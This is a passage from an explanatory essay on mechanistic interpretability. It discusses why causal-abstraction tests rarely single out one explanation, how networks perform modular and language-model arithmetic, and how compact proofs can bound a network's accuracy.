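XOR also makes it especially hard to tell explanations apart. Two bits have only four combinations, so a swap test has only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This shows that the problem can occur with realistic data, but the part of the network they searched was again tiny, with three neurons per layer.

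Many of the explanations also differ less than the totals suggest, because the researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network runs could ignore those differences. But these tests still don't give a single answer for the XOR network, because at least two different algorithms fit it perfectly.

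### With a free choice of map, every algorithm fits

In these experiments, each variable had to correspond to a group of neurons. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that a perfect map then exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
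2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Every possible answer is reachable from every layer, meaning that some activations there lead the network to give it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map. For a layer that has to hold one variable, V, the map describes the activations with two new numbers, one for V and one spare. Either number alone identifies the input. For example, the activations for input 3 might become (3, 3) and those for input 9 might become (9, 9). To find the value of V, we use the first number to look up the input, then run the algorithm on that input until it computes V.

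Swapping V from input 9 into a run on input 3 changes the code to (9, 3). This code never occurs in a normal run, so the map can still assign any unused activations to it. The algorithm determines what the answer should be when V comes from input 9 and everything else comes from input 3. By the third assumption, some activations in this layer make the network give that answer, and the map assigns those to (9, 3). Doing the same for every mismatched code makes the IIA 100 percent. A different algorithm can use the same codes, and only the activations assigned to the mismatched codes have to change. The full proof repeats these steps layer by layer.

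The construction closely resembles Chalmers's device with the list of inputs. In both cases, the system only has to keep a record of its input, and the person who builds the mapping does the rest of the computation. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. Requiring an algorithm's parts to correspond to separate parts of the system does not rule out the construction, because the map can redefine the parts.

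Whether the theorem applies depends mostly on the second assumption. The hand-built equality network violates it by giving some different inputs the same activations, which is why a swap could rule out the rival algorithm. Few networks are likely to do this. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every input different activations if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a trained equality network and found no two with the same activations.

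### Perfect scores on untrained language models

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so the researchers also tried to learn such maps. They compared maps that use the neurons as they are, linear maps like those of DAS, and nonlinear maps built from a reversible neural network. On the equality task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which seems to show where the network stores the results of its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, however, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80 percent.

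The results on language models were more extreme. The researchers tested Pythia, a family of open models, on the gift-giving sentences that Makelov and colleagues had used with GPT-2. The model has to name the recipient, and the algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models had learned nothing, so they also violate the theorem's fifth assumption, and the map itself must have learned how to get the right name out of the network.

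In practice, a flexible map can fit some wrong algorithms, but not all of them. The alternative algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first object, stayed at chance level with all three kinds of map, as it had with DAS. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99 percent on those examples, but with the full training set it could not get above 55 percent even on its training data. The map that the theorem guarantees was apparently too complicated for this reversible network to represent.

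### The dilemma about linear maps

These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. If they allow only linear maps, they assume that the network stores its variables linearly, and they may miss variables stored in other ways.

Some variables do need a nonlinear map, at least in small networks. Geiger and colleagues cite recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, which store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. The sequence "a b" might be stored as the vector for a plus one tenth of the vector for b, and "b a" as the vector for b plus one tenth of the vector for a. No fixed direction then holds the first symbol, because both positions use the same directions at different scales. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable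 in a pretrained large language model that has turned out to need a nonlinear map. This is only somewhat encouraging, because most searches have used linear methods, which could not have found one.

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed solutions included checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but none settled the question.

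One pattern in the Pythia experiments seems to favor linear maps. In the largest model, their score rose during training as the model got better at the task, while the most complex nonlinear maps were nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the inference. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have learned part of the solution.

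### Restricting the map

The most direct reply is to keep the map simple anyway. Networks multiply their activations by weights at almost every step, so later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly. A simple map such as a rotation also can't look up an input and run an algorithm on it, as the map in the proof does. This is a good defence against triviality, but it can't guarantee a unique explanation. The XOR network had 159 perfect mappings even though the researchers used its neurons directly, without a rotation.

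Méloux and colleagues suggest making the test stricter by also requiring causal evidence that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out don't matter. This should eliminate some rival mappings, but nobody has yet counted how many would remain.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues don't think the definition of implementation needs repair. They consider a different algorithm for the equality task:

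```
D1 = 1 if A1 == A2 else 0
D2 = 1 if (A1 == A2) == (A3 == A4) else 0
C  = D2
```

This algorithm never stores whether the last two bits are equal, but an observer can work it out by checking whether D1 and D2 agree. With this translation, the algorithm implements the original one, which compares each pair separately. The interventions are awkward, because setting the original's first variable, B1, to 1 requires setting D1 to 1 and also rewriting the rule for D2 so that it compares only the last two bits. But every such intervention has the predicted effect, so the translation does let someone control the system.

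Geiger and colleagues therefore accept that the second algorithm implements the first if such translations are allowed, but they deny that this makes the first a good explanation of the second. People have usually seen only a sample of a system's behaviour and want an explanation to tell them what it will do in new situations or after more training, not just to account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, with both pairs matching or both differing. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that depends on an artificial translation gives no reason to expect this.

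The Pythia experiments support this reply. The main test used new sentences, but the names in them also occurred in training. When Sutter and colleagues evaluated on entirely different names, nonlinear maps no longer worked on the random model. On the trained model they still scored perfectly, and linear maps did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without restricting the map. The experiments also show that new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs are not a hard enough test.

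We can't always choose between algorithms by comparing their predictions. All 56 formulas for XOR give the same outputs on the four possible inputs. The formulas might imply different predictions about what the network would learn next, but deriving these would require a theory of how training changes the network. Geiger and colleagues agree that such predictions depend on how a system learns, which causal abstraction alone doesn't describe.

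### Counting the length of the map

We can also rule out artificial explanations by measuring the combined length of the algorithm and the map. Putnam's mapping has to list the rock's states one by one, so it is at least as long as the run it describes. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the point with a list of consecutive integers, which could "implement" any program if we map each integer to one step of the program's run, but such a mapping only lists the steps. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof has a similar fault because it needs a separate entry for every mismatched code. By contrast, the map for the hand-built equality network needs one short rule per variable.

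Experiments suggest that the complexity of the map is informative. For the largest Pythia model, a nonlinear map with eight layers fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. The trained model therefore needs a much simpler map than the randomly initialized model. Geiger and colleagues add that learning systems seem to favor compact solutions, so a short algorithm may also be more likely to match what a network has learned.

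Preferring short descriptions requires a way to trade length against accuracy, and there is no agreed way to do this. If a linear map scores 90 percent and a much larger one scores 99, it is unclear which gives the better explanation. The length of an algorithm also depends on the language it is written in. For the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They ask whether one should reject an entirely different candidate because it has one more node.

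### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps a network doesn't need a single explanation. A program and a circuit diagram can both be right because they describe the network at different levels. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. For an engineer who wants to change a network's answers, any explanation that reliably shows which activations to change is good enough. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable as long as researchers state what their explanation is for.

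It is less satisfactory when the purpose is to find out what steps a network takes. The explanations of the XOR network were all at the same level and for the same behaviour, so a difference in purpose can't reconcile them. A neuron that computes "or" under one explanation may compute "and" under another. Reporting only the first explanation that passes a swap test would give a false impression of certainty. It would be more accurate to report which rival algorithms were tried and which failed, since the test can rule algorithms out even when it can't single one out.

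### Do two networks share an algorithm?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva ask whether two networks have the same interpretation, without specifying what that interpretation is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If a small model and a large one had equivalent interpretations on some task, researchers could study the small model and apply what they learn to the large one.

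Their method, Congruity, compares two models in three steps:

1. Make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. A variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Measure how similar two models' activations are by testing how well a linear function can turn one set into the other, in both directions.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model, and repeat this many times.

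If both models share an interpretation, the other model should be just like one more variant, and the model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s counts how often a model was closer to its own variant, with two comparisons per round. Over 100 rounds, s would be about 100 for two equivalent models, which gives a score of 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 200 and the score is 0.

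Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. The models had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each program. Networks with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related, as well as whether they are the same.

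They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. The scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. By this measure, Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters were equivalent. However, models in one family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The method also still requires someone to find a circuit, though not to interpret it, because the researchers used the circuits from those earlier studies to make the variants.

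A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next token of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles and prepositions. This pattern is as expected, but the score of 0.48 is hard to interpret without known algorithms to compare with.

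Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, and vice versa, up to some error terms. One of these terms measures how much implementations of the same interpretation can differ. If any alignment map is allowed, this term is as large as it can be, because almost every network then implements every interpretation, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Similar activations would then show nothing. The method therefore needs a restriction on the maps too. Because it uses linear functions to compare activations, it may also misjudge networks that store information in more complicated shapes.

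## Do trained networks use algorithms or collections of heuristics?

A short program can explain a network only if the network follows an orderly procedure. If the network has memorised its answers or combines thousands of unrelated rules of thumb, an accurate program will be about as long as the list of answers or rules. Huang and colleagues could decompile most of the transformers that generalised to longer inputs and hardly any of the others, so some networks seem to follow orderly procedures while others don't.

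### Reasons to expect programs

Many interpretability researchers suspect that training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. The theoretical model for this idea is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. In Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can do this in full, but these researchers suspect that gradient descent reaches similar results by other means.

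Much of the evidence is indirect. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that an image classifier which did well on new images could also memorise random labels for its training images. It could therefore have memorised the real labels too, yet it learned something that carried over to new images. A preference for short programs would explain this, because a short program can use a few regularities to produce the real labels, while random labels require a long table. The size of the inputs that networks can handle is further evidence. The number of parameters a network needs to approximate arbitrary smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Practical networks can process images of a million pixels, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Programs have such a structure, since they build complicated operations from simple steps that each use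 only a few values.

These arguments make it likely that training favours some kind of regularity, but the regularity need not take the form of a program. Nobody has defined precisely what it means for weights to contain one program rather than another. Weights can change gradually from implementing one program to implementing a different one, and nothing marks the point where the program changes. Clear examples of programs in trained networks are also rare. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran Atari games, they learned little about how it worked, although it certainly ran programs. The reply is fair, but it means that failing to find a program never counts against the hypothesis.

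Even if networks run programs, people may not be able to understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the view that people can understand them the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, provided the intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Both forms assume people have as much time, note-taking and help from tools as they need. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which affect the network's computation but cannot be translated into human terms.

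Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form of the principle is true. They don't argue that it is true, and they leave the complexity class undefined, so nobody can test the principle yet. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics. Even if true, the principle wouldn't guarantee short programs, because a person might understand each of ten thousand rules separately and still have no brief description of what they do together.

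### Adding on a circle

The best-understood learned algorithm performs *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out how it computes the answer.

The network places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. With P as the modulus and k as a whole number, it uses the angle w = 2πk/P for each unit. The algorithm has four steps:

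1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Score each possible answer c by
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Repeat this for several values of k and add up the scores.

The score in step 3 is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. On an ordinary clock, with P = 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 6, we start with the angles 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. Three of the possible answers then score as follows:

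| Answer c | Angle | Cosine, sine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60° | 0.5, 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 90° | 0, 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 240° | −0.5, −0.87 | −1 |

With 113 positions on the circle, the best wrong answer for any single k scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 for k = 14, but if all five values count equally, it scores only 1.4 in total, while the correct answer scores 5.

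Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single k explains over 85 percent of each neuron's variation. A weighted sum of the five scores explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this sum reduced the network's error on test data to about a fifth of its original value. When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing. The rest of the activity is apparently mostly noise, as in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, where a formula for a model's vectors worked better than the vectors themselves.

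### From memorising to calculating

The same network first memorised its training examples. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*.

To see what changed, the researchers measured how well the network did with only the five key waves and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it relied on memorised answers. The trigonometric algorithm then developed gradually until about pass 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low during this time and jumped only in the next phase, when the network lost its memorised answers.

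This fits the idea that training searches for simple programs, but here the preference for a simple program came from weight decay, which penalises large weights. The trigonometric algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, and without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok this task. A preference for small weights might not always favour the short algorithm.

Networks that generate images can learn the algorithm too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a model that has to generate an image of the sum of two pictured numbers. When each number had just one image, this model also grokked the task, encoding numbers as waves and combining them with trigonometric identities.

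### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks solve modular addition differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm above the *Clock* and compares an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant regardless of the input. Both learned addition modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles, but only the ordinary transformer used the Clock. Step 2 of the Clock multiplies values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible.

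The transformer with constant attention used an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the *Pizza*. It averages the two vectors, which gives the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On the 12-hour clock, the line for the answer 2 runs through 30° and 210°. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 30°, and the midpoints for 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 lie on the opposite side of the centre, at 210°. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, which is like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

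Doubling the angle makes the two sides of the line equivalent, because 2 × 210° = 420° and 2 × 30° = 60° are the same direction. The network can approximate this without multiplication, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it causes the algorithm's main weakness. If a and b are opposite each other on the circle, as in 10 + 4, their midpoint is the centre, and every answer scores zero.

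This difference allowed the researchers to tell the algorithms apart. They restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The network's accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. The network runs several copies of the Pizza in parallel, and pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. Three further circles, arranged so that pairs nearly opposite on one of the first three end up close together, brought accuracy to 100 percent.

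Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention could depend on the input. Networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock as this dependence increased, and wider networks switched at a higher level of dependence. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using different circles for each.

Most of the networks trained on this task used neither of the two best-understood algorithms in a recognisable form. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent had clearly circular representations. Among those with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how these networks add. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some networks that failed it may still use circles in part.

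*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The solutions vary considerably in detail. For example, one-layer transformers use only a few values of k, while the number used by one-layer MLPs is about half the modulus. Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

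### Narrow rules in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, along with many other skills. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The prompts covered all four basic operations and used only numbers that the models read as single tokens.

They swapped in activations from other prompts and found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96 percent of the full model's performance, on a measure based on the logit of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

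Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another responds when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They took the 3,200 most important neurons in Llama3-8B for each operation, and an automatic procedure assigned 91 percent of them to at least one type of heuristic.

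To test whether the heuristics matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on prompts that the heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. The model didn't fail completely, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced it to almost zero.

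They also looked for an earlier mechanism in checkpoints from Pythia's training, starting at the first one that could do arithmetic well. The heuristics were already present in that checkpoint and developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced another mechanism. This is unlike grokking, where a general algorithm replaces memorised answers.

The word "heuristic" may make the mechanism seem cruder than it is. A neuron that responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 has to receive something close to that answer, so part of the subtraction happens before or within the neuron. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

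### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 percent.

They found that each model represents a number approximately as a *helix*, a line combined with several circles:

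helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first entry gives the size of the number. The position on the T = 10 circle repeats every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit, and the T = 2 circle distinguishes odd numbers from even ones.

To check that GPT-J uses this helix, they gave it a sum, replaced the activations for the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the new number's actual activations. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical summary, achieved 6.13 with the same number of dimensions, and a polynomial achieved 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success. But the helix did worse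 than principal component analysis on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably misses something that the model uses for those tasks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into helix(a + b), and later MLPs convert this into logits. The main evidence is that helix(a + b) fits the activations at the last position well. At some layers, it did better with nine dimensions than a statistical summary did with 27.

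This shows what the model has computed, but it is weaker evidence of how the model computed it, because other methods could give the same result. The Pizza algorithm also produces a vector that points towards a + b, and a large group of neurons with narrow rules could too.

In 2025, Anthropic described a similar division of the calculation in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network combines rough values to get about 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The two paths resemble two parts of the helix, the line for size and the circle for the last digit.

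### Months, weekdays and hours

Language models often represent weekdays and months on circles too. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around a circle of twelve.

They used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either one with over 95 percent accuracy. After it, the accuracy of swapping the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, but they could swap the result instead. The same pattern appeared for weekdays and hours, and less cleanly for ordinary addition.

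Swapping results between tasks showed that the tasks share a representation. When the researchers transferred the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they transferred the result of a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, and never a month. These counts include answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The waves that the model uses for sums have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so the waves alone can't distinguish 14 from 114.

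Most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of its total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the MLP's other neurons reduced it only to 86 percent, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with a period of 10 together produce a vector at the angle for 2, the last digit of 22. Switching off the two neurons with a period of 2 made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer, as one would expect if these neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones.

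### One mechanism in different detail?

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a trigonometric algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues describe a bag of heuristics. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. One neuron in Llama suggests how both descriptions could be correct. On questions about time, one of its two inputs responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron multiplies the two, so it responds to "six hours after 15:00". This is a narrow heuristic on its own, but together with the other neurons of period 5, it helps compute the remainder when the sum is divided by five.

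Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe can be read in the same way. A rule for even numbers is part of a wave with period 2, and a rule for results in a certain range gives a rough estimate of size. They accept that models use such waves but consider them part of a more complex mechanism. The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection, whereas the 28 neurons form groups that each complete a definite part of the calculation.

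For addition, the evidence now favours some organisation. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that contribute to the representation of the sum, which made them more likely to find an orderly group, but when they switched off all the others, the layer still made most of its contribution to addition. They analysed these neurons only in one layer of one model, though. For other operations, the case for heuristics is stronger. The helix fits multiplication and division less well, and about 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation are not important for the others.

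It is also unclear what larger models do. The largest open model in these studies is Llama3-70B, and all the models studied are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

### How long would the program be?

If the trigonometric account is right, a program for addition can be very short. It needs one line to score an answer for each period, a term for size and a line to choose the highest score. But this program would always add correctly, so it would agree with GPT-J on only 80.5 percent of the sums and with Pythia on 77.2 percent, both below the 90 percent that Huang and colleagues require. It would agree with Llama3.1-8B on 98 percent and pass, but the expression `a + b` would pass too, so only interventions can show that the model uses waves.

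A program made of heuristics could in principle reproduce the mistakes as well. For addition in Llama3-8B, it would need about 3,200 rules, one for each important neuron, and 9 percent of these neurons have no pattern that Nikankin and colleagues could classify. It would also have to specify how strongly each neuron supports each answer. They found that when the model answered incorrectly, the heuristics gave slightly less total support to the right answer, although no fewer of them applied. A list of rules without their strengths would therefore miss the main cause of error that the researchers identified.

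A program can also be short and still show where a model goes wrong. For the question about months, Feucht and colleagues' account comes to two lines:

```python
total = month_number + offset        # 8 + 6 = 14
answer = months[(total - 1) % 12]    # February
```

The first line matches a step the researchers could locate and change. The model often computes the correct sum even when its final answer is wrong. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", swaps into addition problems revealed the correct sum, here 30, in 63 percent of cases. The second line is only a placeholder, because Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts a sum into a month. They also found that the model can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12. For offsets of up to a year, most of its errors occur when the answer runs past December, which is when the `% 12` in the second line matters.

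## Can an algorithmic explanation prove or predict how a network behaves?

A program that accurately describes a neural network should let people predict how the network will behave on untested inputs. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed an ambitious version of this idea. A network would first learn a task from data. AI tools would then extract what it had learned as a program and prove that the program meets a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what it must and must not do. People wouldn't have to trust the tools, because checking a finished proof is simple and mechanical, however hard the proof was to find.

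### From a verified program to a verified network

Parts of this plan already work on a small scale. For example, MIPS extracted a program for ten-bit addition, and Michaud and colleagues verified the program. But their proof applies to the network only to the extent that the network agrees with the program.

The difference matters most for rare failures. Suppose a program matches a network on 90 percent of inputs, the threshold Huang and colleagues use for their decompiled transformers, and someone proves that the program never gives a certain dangerous answer. The network could still give that answer on any of the other 10 percent.

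One way to close the gap is to run the program instead of the network. The network is then needed only to discover the program, and its errors no longer matter. This works for adding binary numbers, but not yet for a whole language model.

The alternative is to prove that the program and the network agree on every input. Ten-bit addition has only about a million pairs of numbers, so a computer could try them all. Most tasks have too many possible inputs for that, so the proof has to be based on the network's weights. Researchers can then also leave out the program and prove something about the network directly, using an explanation of its algorithm to keep the proof short.

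### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this direct route. They prove statements of the form

b ≤ average score of the network over all inputs.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation gives a valid bound for any network with a given architecture. The second is the calculation itself, which a computer carries out on the weights of one particular network to get b. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the calculation as a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation as inputs. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, which is far longer than the argument.

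An empty proof shows only that the accuracy is at least zero, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. Understanding the mechanism helps because one calculation can then cover many inputs. The researchers have to set whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would hurt the network most, so a wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one. Causal scrubbing instead uses values from random inputs.

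Most earlier work on verifying neural networks proves that small changes to one particular input won't change the network's answer. Gross and colleagues' bounds cover all inputs together.

### The largest of four numbers

In one experiment, 151 small transformers learned to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. On average, the models are right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

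All the models work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 raises a number's attention score by about 1.24, so 31 gets 3.44 times as much attention as a single 30. If the input contains 31 once and 30 three times, the head gives 31 a share of 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53 percent. A rough calculation from the average weights puts the logit of 31 only about 1.5 above that of 30. A proof that overestimates the model's smaller, unexplained terms by more than this margin can't certify that the model gets the input right, even though it does.

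The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. Take the input 5, 20, 31, 12. The researchers show that the model must get this input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, which contain only the largest number (31), the last number (12) and copies of one other number (5 or 20). The proof therefore only needs to check combinations of three numbers. The order of the numbers barely affects these models, so the proof can assume the worst possible order without weakening the result much.

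Shorter proofs also avoid going through every combination of three numbers. For numbers well below the largest, they use the worst case among them instead of treating each one separately. They also separate effects that occur together. For example, the last number has a small direct effect on the answer, and the proofs take the worst value of this effect once and use it everywhere.

Separating effects can waste a lot of accuracy. Suppose we want the minimum of f + g, where both depend on y:

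| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | between 9 and 11 |
| y = 1 | 10 | between −1 and 1 |

The true minimum of f + g is 9. Adding their separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, because f is smallest at y = 0 and g is smallest at y = 1. Moving g's average for each y (10 at y = 0 and 0 at y = 1) into f makes f equal 10 in both rows and leaves g between −1 and 1, so the separate minimums add up to 10 − 1 = 9. For proofs based on pairs of numbers, this step raised the best bound from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

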